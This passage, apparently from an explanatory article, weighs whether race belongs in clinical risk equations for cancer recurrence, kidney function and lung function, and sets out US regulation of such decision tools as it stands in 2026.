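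The gain in ranking was tiny, with the AUROC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Missing family histories also cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose a tenth of people have a family history that multiplies their risk by 1.74, and half of them don't report it. Those who do report it still have about 1.7 times the risk of everyone else, because people with unreported histories are a small part of that larger group. For the association to disappear, many reported histories would have to be wrong, or family history would have to matter less among Black participants for some other reason. Zink and colleagues found similar results when they coded family history differently and when they added education, income and insurance. The model with race predicts better whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether better records could make race unnecessary.

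### Replies, and measuring the cause directly

Defenders of removing race can reply that better calibration justifies including it only if the recorded outcomes are accurate, which they will not be if doctors miss more disease in one group than in another. Zink and colleagues accept this limitation.

Much of the disagreement also depends on what the equation is for. A kidney equation estimates a quantity that researchers can measure, and a recurrence model predicts an event they can observe, so they can test whether including race makes the estimates more accurate. A lung equation defines what counts as normal, and measuring more healthy people cannot settle whether that definition should include a group's lower average. The better test is whether a given lung volume carries the same risk in every group, and *Lung Function Trajectory* reports that low lung function has similar implications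 for mortality across racial groups. This makes the case for removing race stronger for lung equations than for cancer recurrence models.

Khor and colleagues describe the remaining dispute as one between two ideas of fairness. One is that patients with the same clinical characteristics should get the same care whatever their race, which supports omitting race. The other is that a group with worse outcomes should get more resources, which supports including race if nothing else can capture the extra risk.

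A better measurement can sometimes make it possible to omit race and keep estimates accurate. Inker and colleagues added cystatin C to the kidney equation and removed race, with a median error of −0.1 units for Black participants and +2.9 for others. About 90% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value, which for Black participants was an improvement on the old creatinine equation with race. A 2024 review, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, reports that Hsu and colleagues similarly found that race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C, whereas removing it from creatinine equations increased the error even after they had accounted for other influences on creatinine. The obstacle is that laboratories need a quick and affordable cystatin C test.

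No equivalent of cystatin C exists yet for cancer recurrence. Khor and colleagues note that researchers have replaced race with other variables in some clinical models without losing accuracy in any group, but developers have to test each replacement. If race improves a risk model's calibration, removing it without a working replacement gives some patients worse estimates, often the patients whom removal was meant to help.

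### Where the equations and the rules stand in 2026

*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the refitted, race-free creatinine equation. A January 2026 review, *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, describes the race-free equation that also uses cystatin C as more accurate, with smaller differences between Black and non-Black people. *CYSTATIN C*, from 2024, reports that the European federation of laboratory medicine still supported the 2009 equation without its term for Black patients. That version had the largest error for Black participants in Inker and colleagues' test. The federation also recommended wider use of cystatin C.

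The American Thoracic Society has recommended the race-neutral lung equations since April 2023. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported in 2025 that it and the University of California, San Francisco had switched, and that other health systems were following. The debate has since moved to the cut-offs. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) argued that all reference equations have limitations and that doctors need to re-evaluate decisions based on thresholds.

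US law restricts discrimination through clinical equations and similar tools but does not ban race as an input. A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include simple equations as well as AI. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* gives 1 May 2025 as the deadline for these organisations to start making reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools. It also warns that changing policy priorities and a major reorganisation of the federal health department have made future enforcement less clear.

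In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the same rule. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), published on 2 June, lists the affected provisions, all of which concern gender identity. The section on decision tools is not among them, and the notice confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. On 1 June, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against racial discrimination.

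The duty to identify tools covers those that use race or another protected characteristic as an input. A model that omits race and underestimates Black patients' risk falls outside that duty, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to it. A hospital that checks its tools only for race terms could therefore miss the kind of error Khor and colleagues found.
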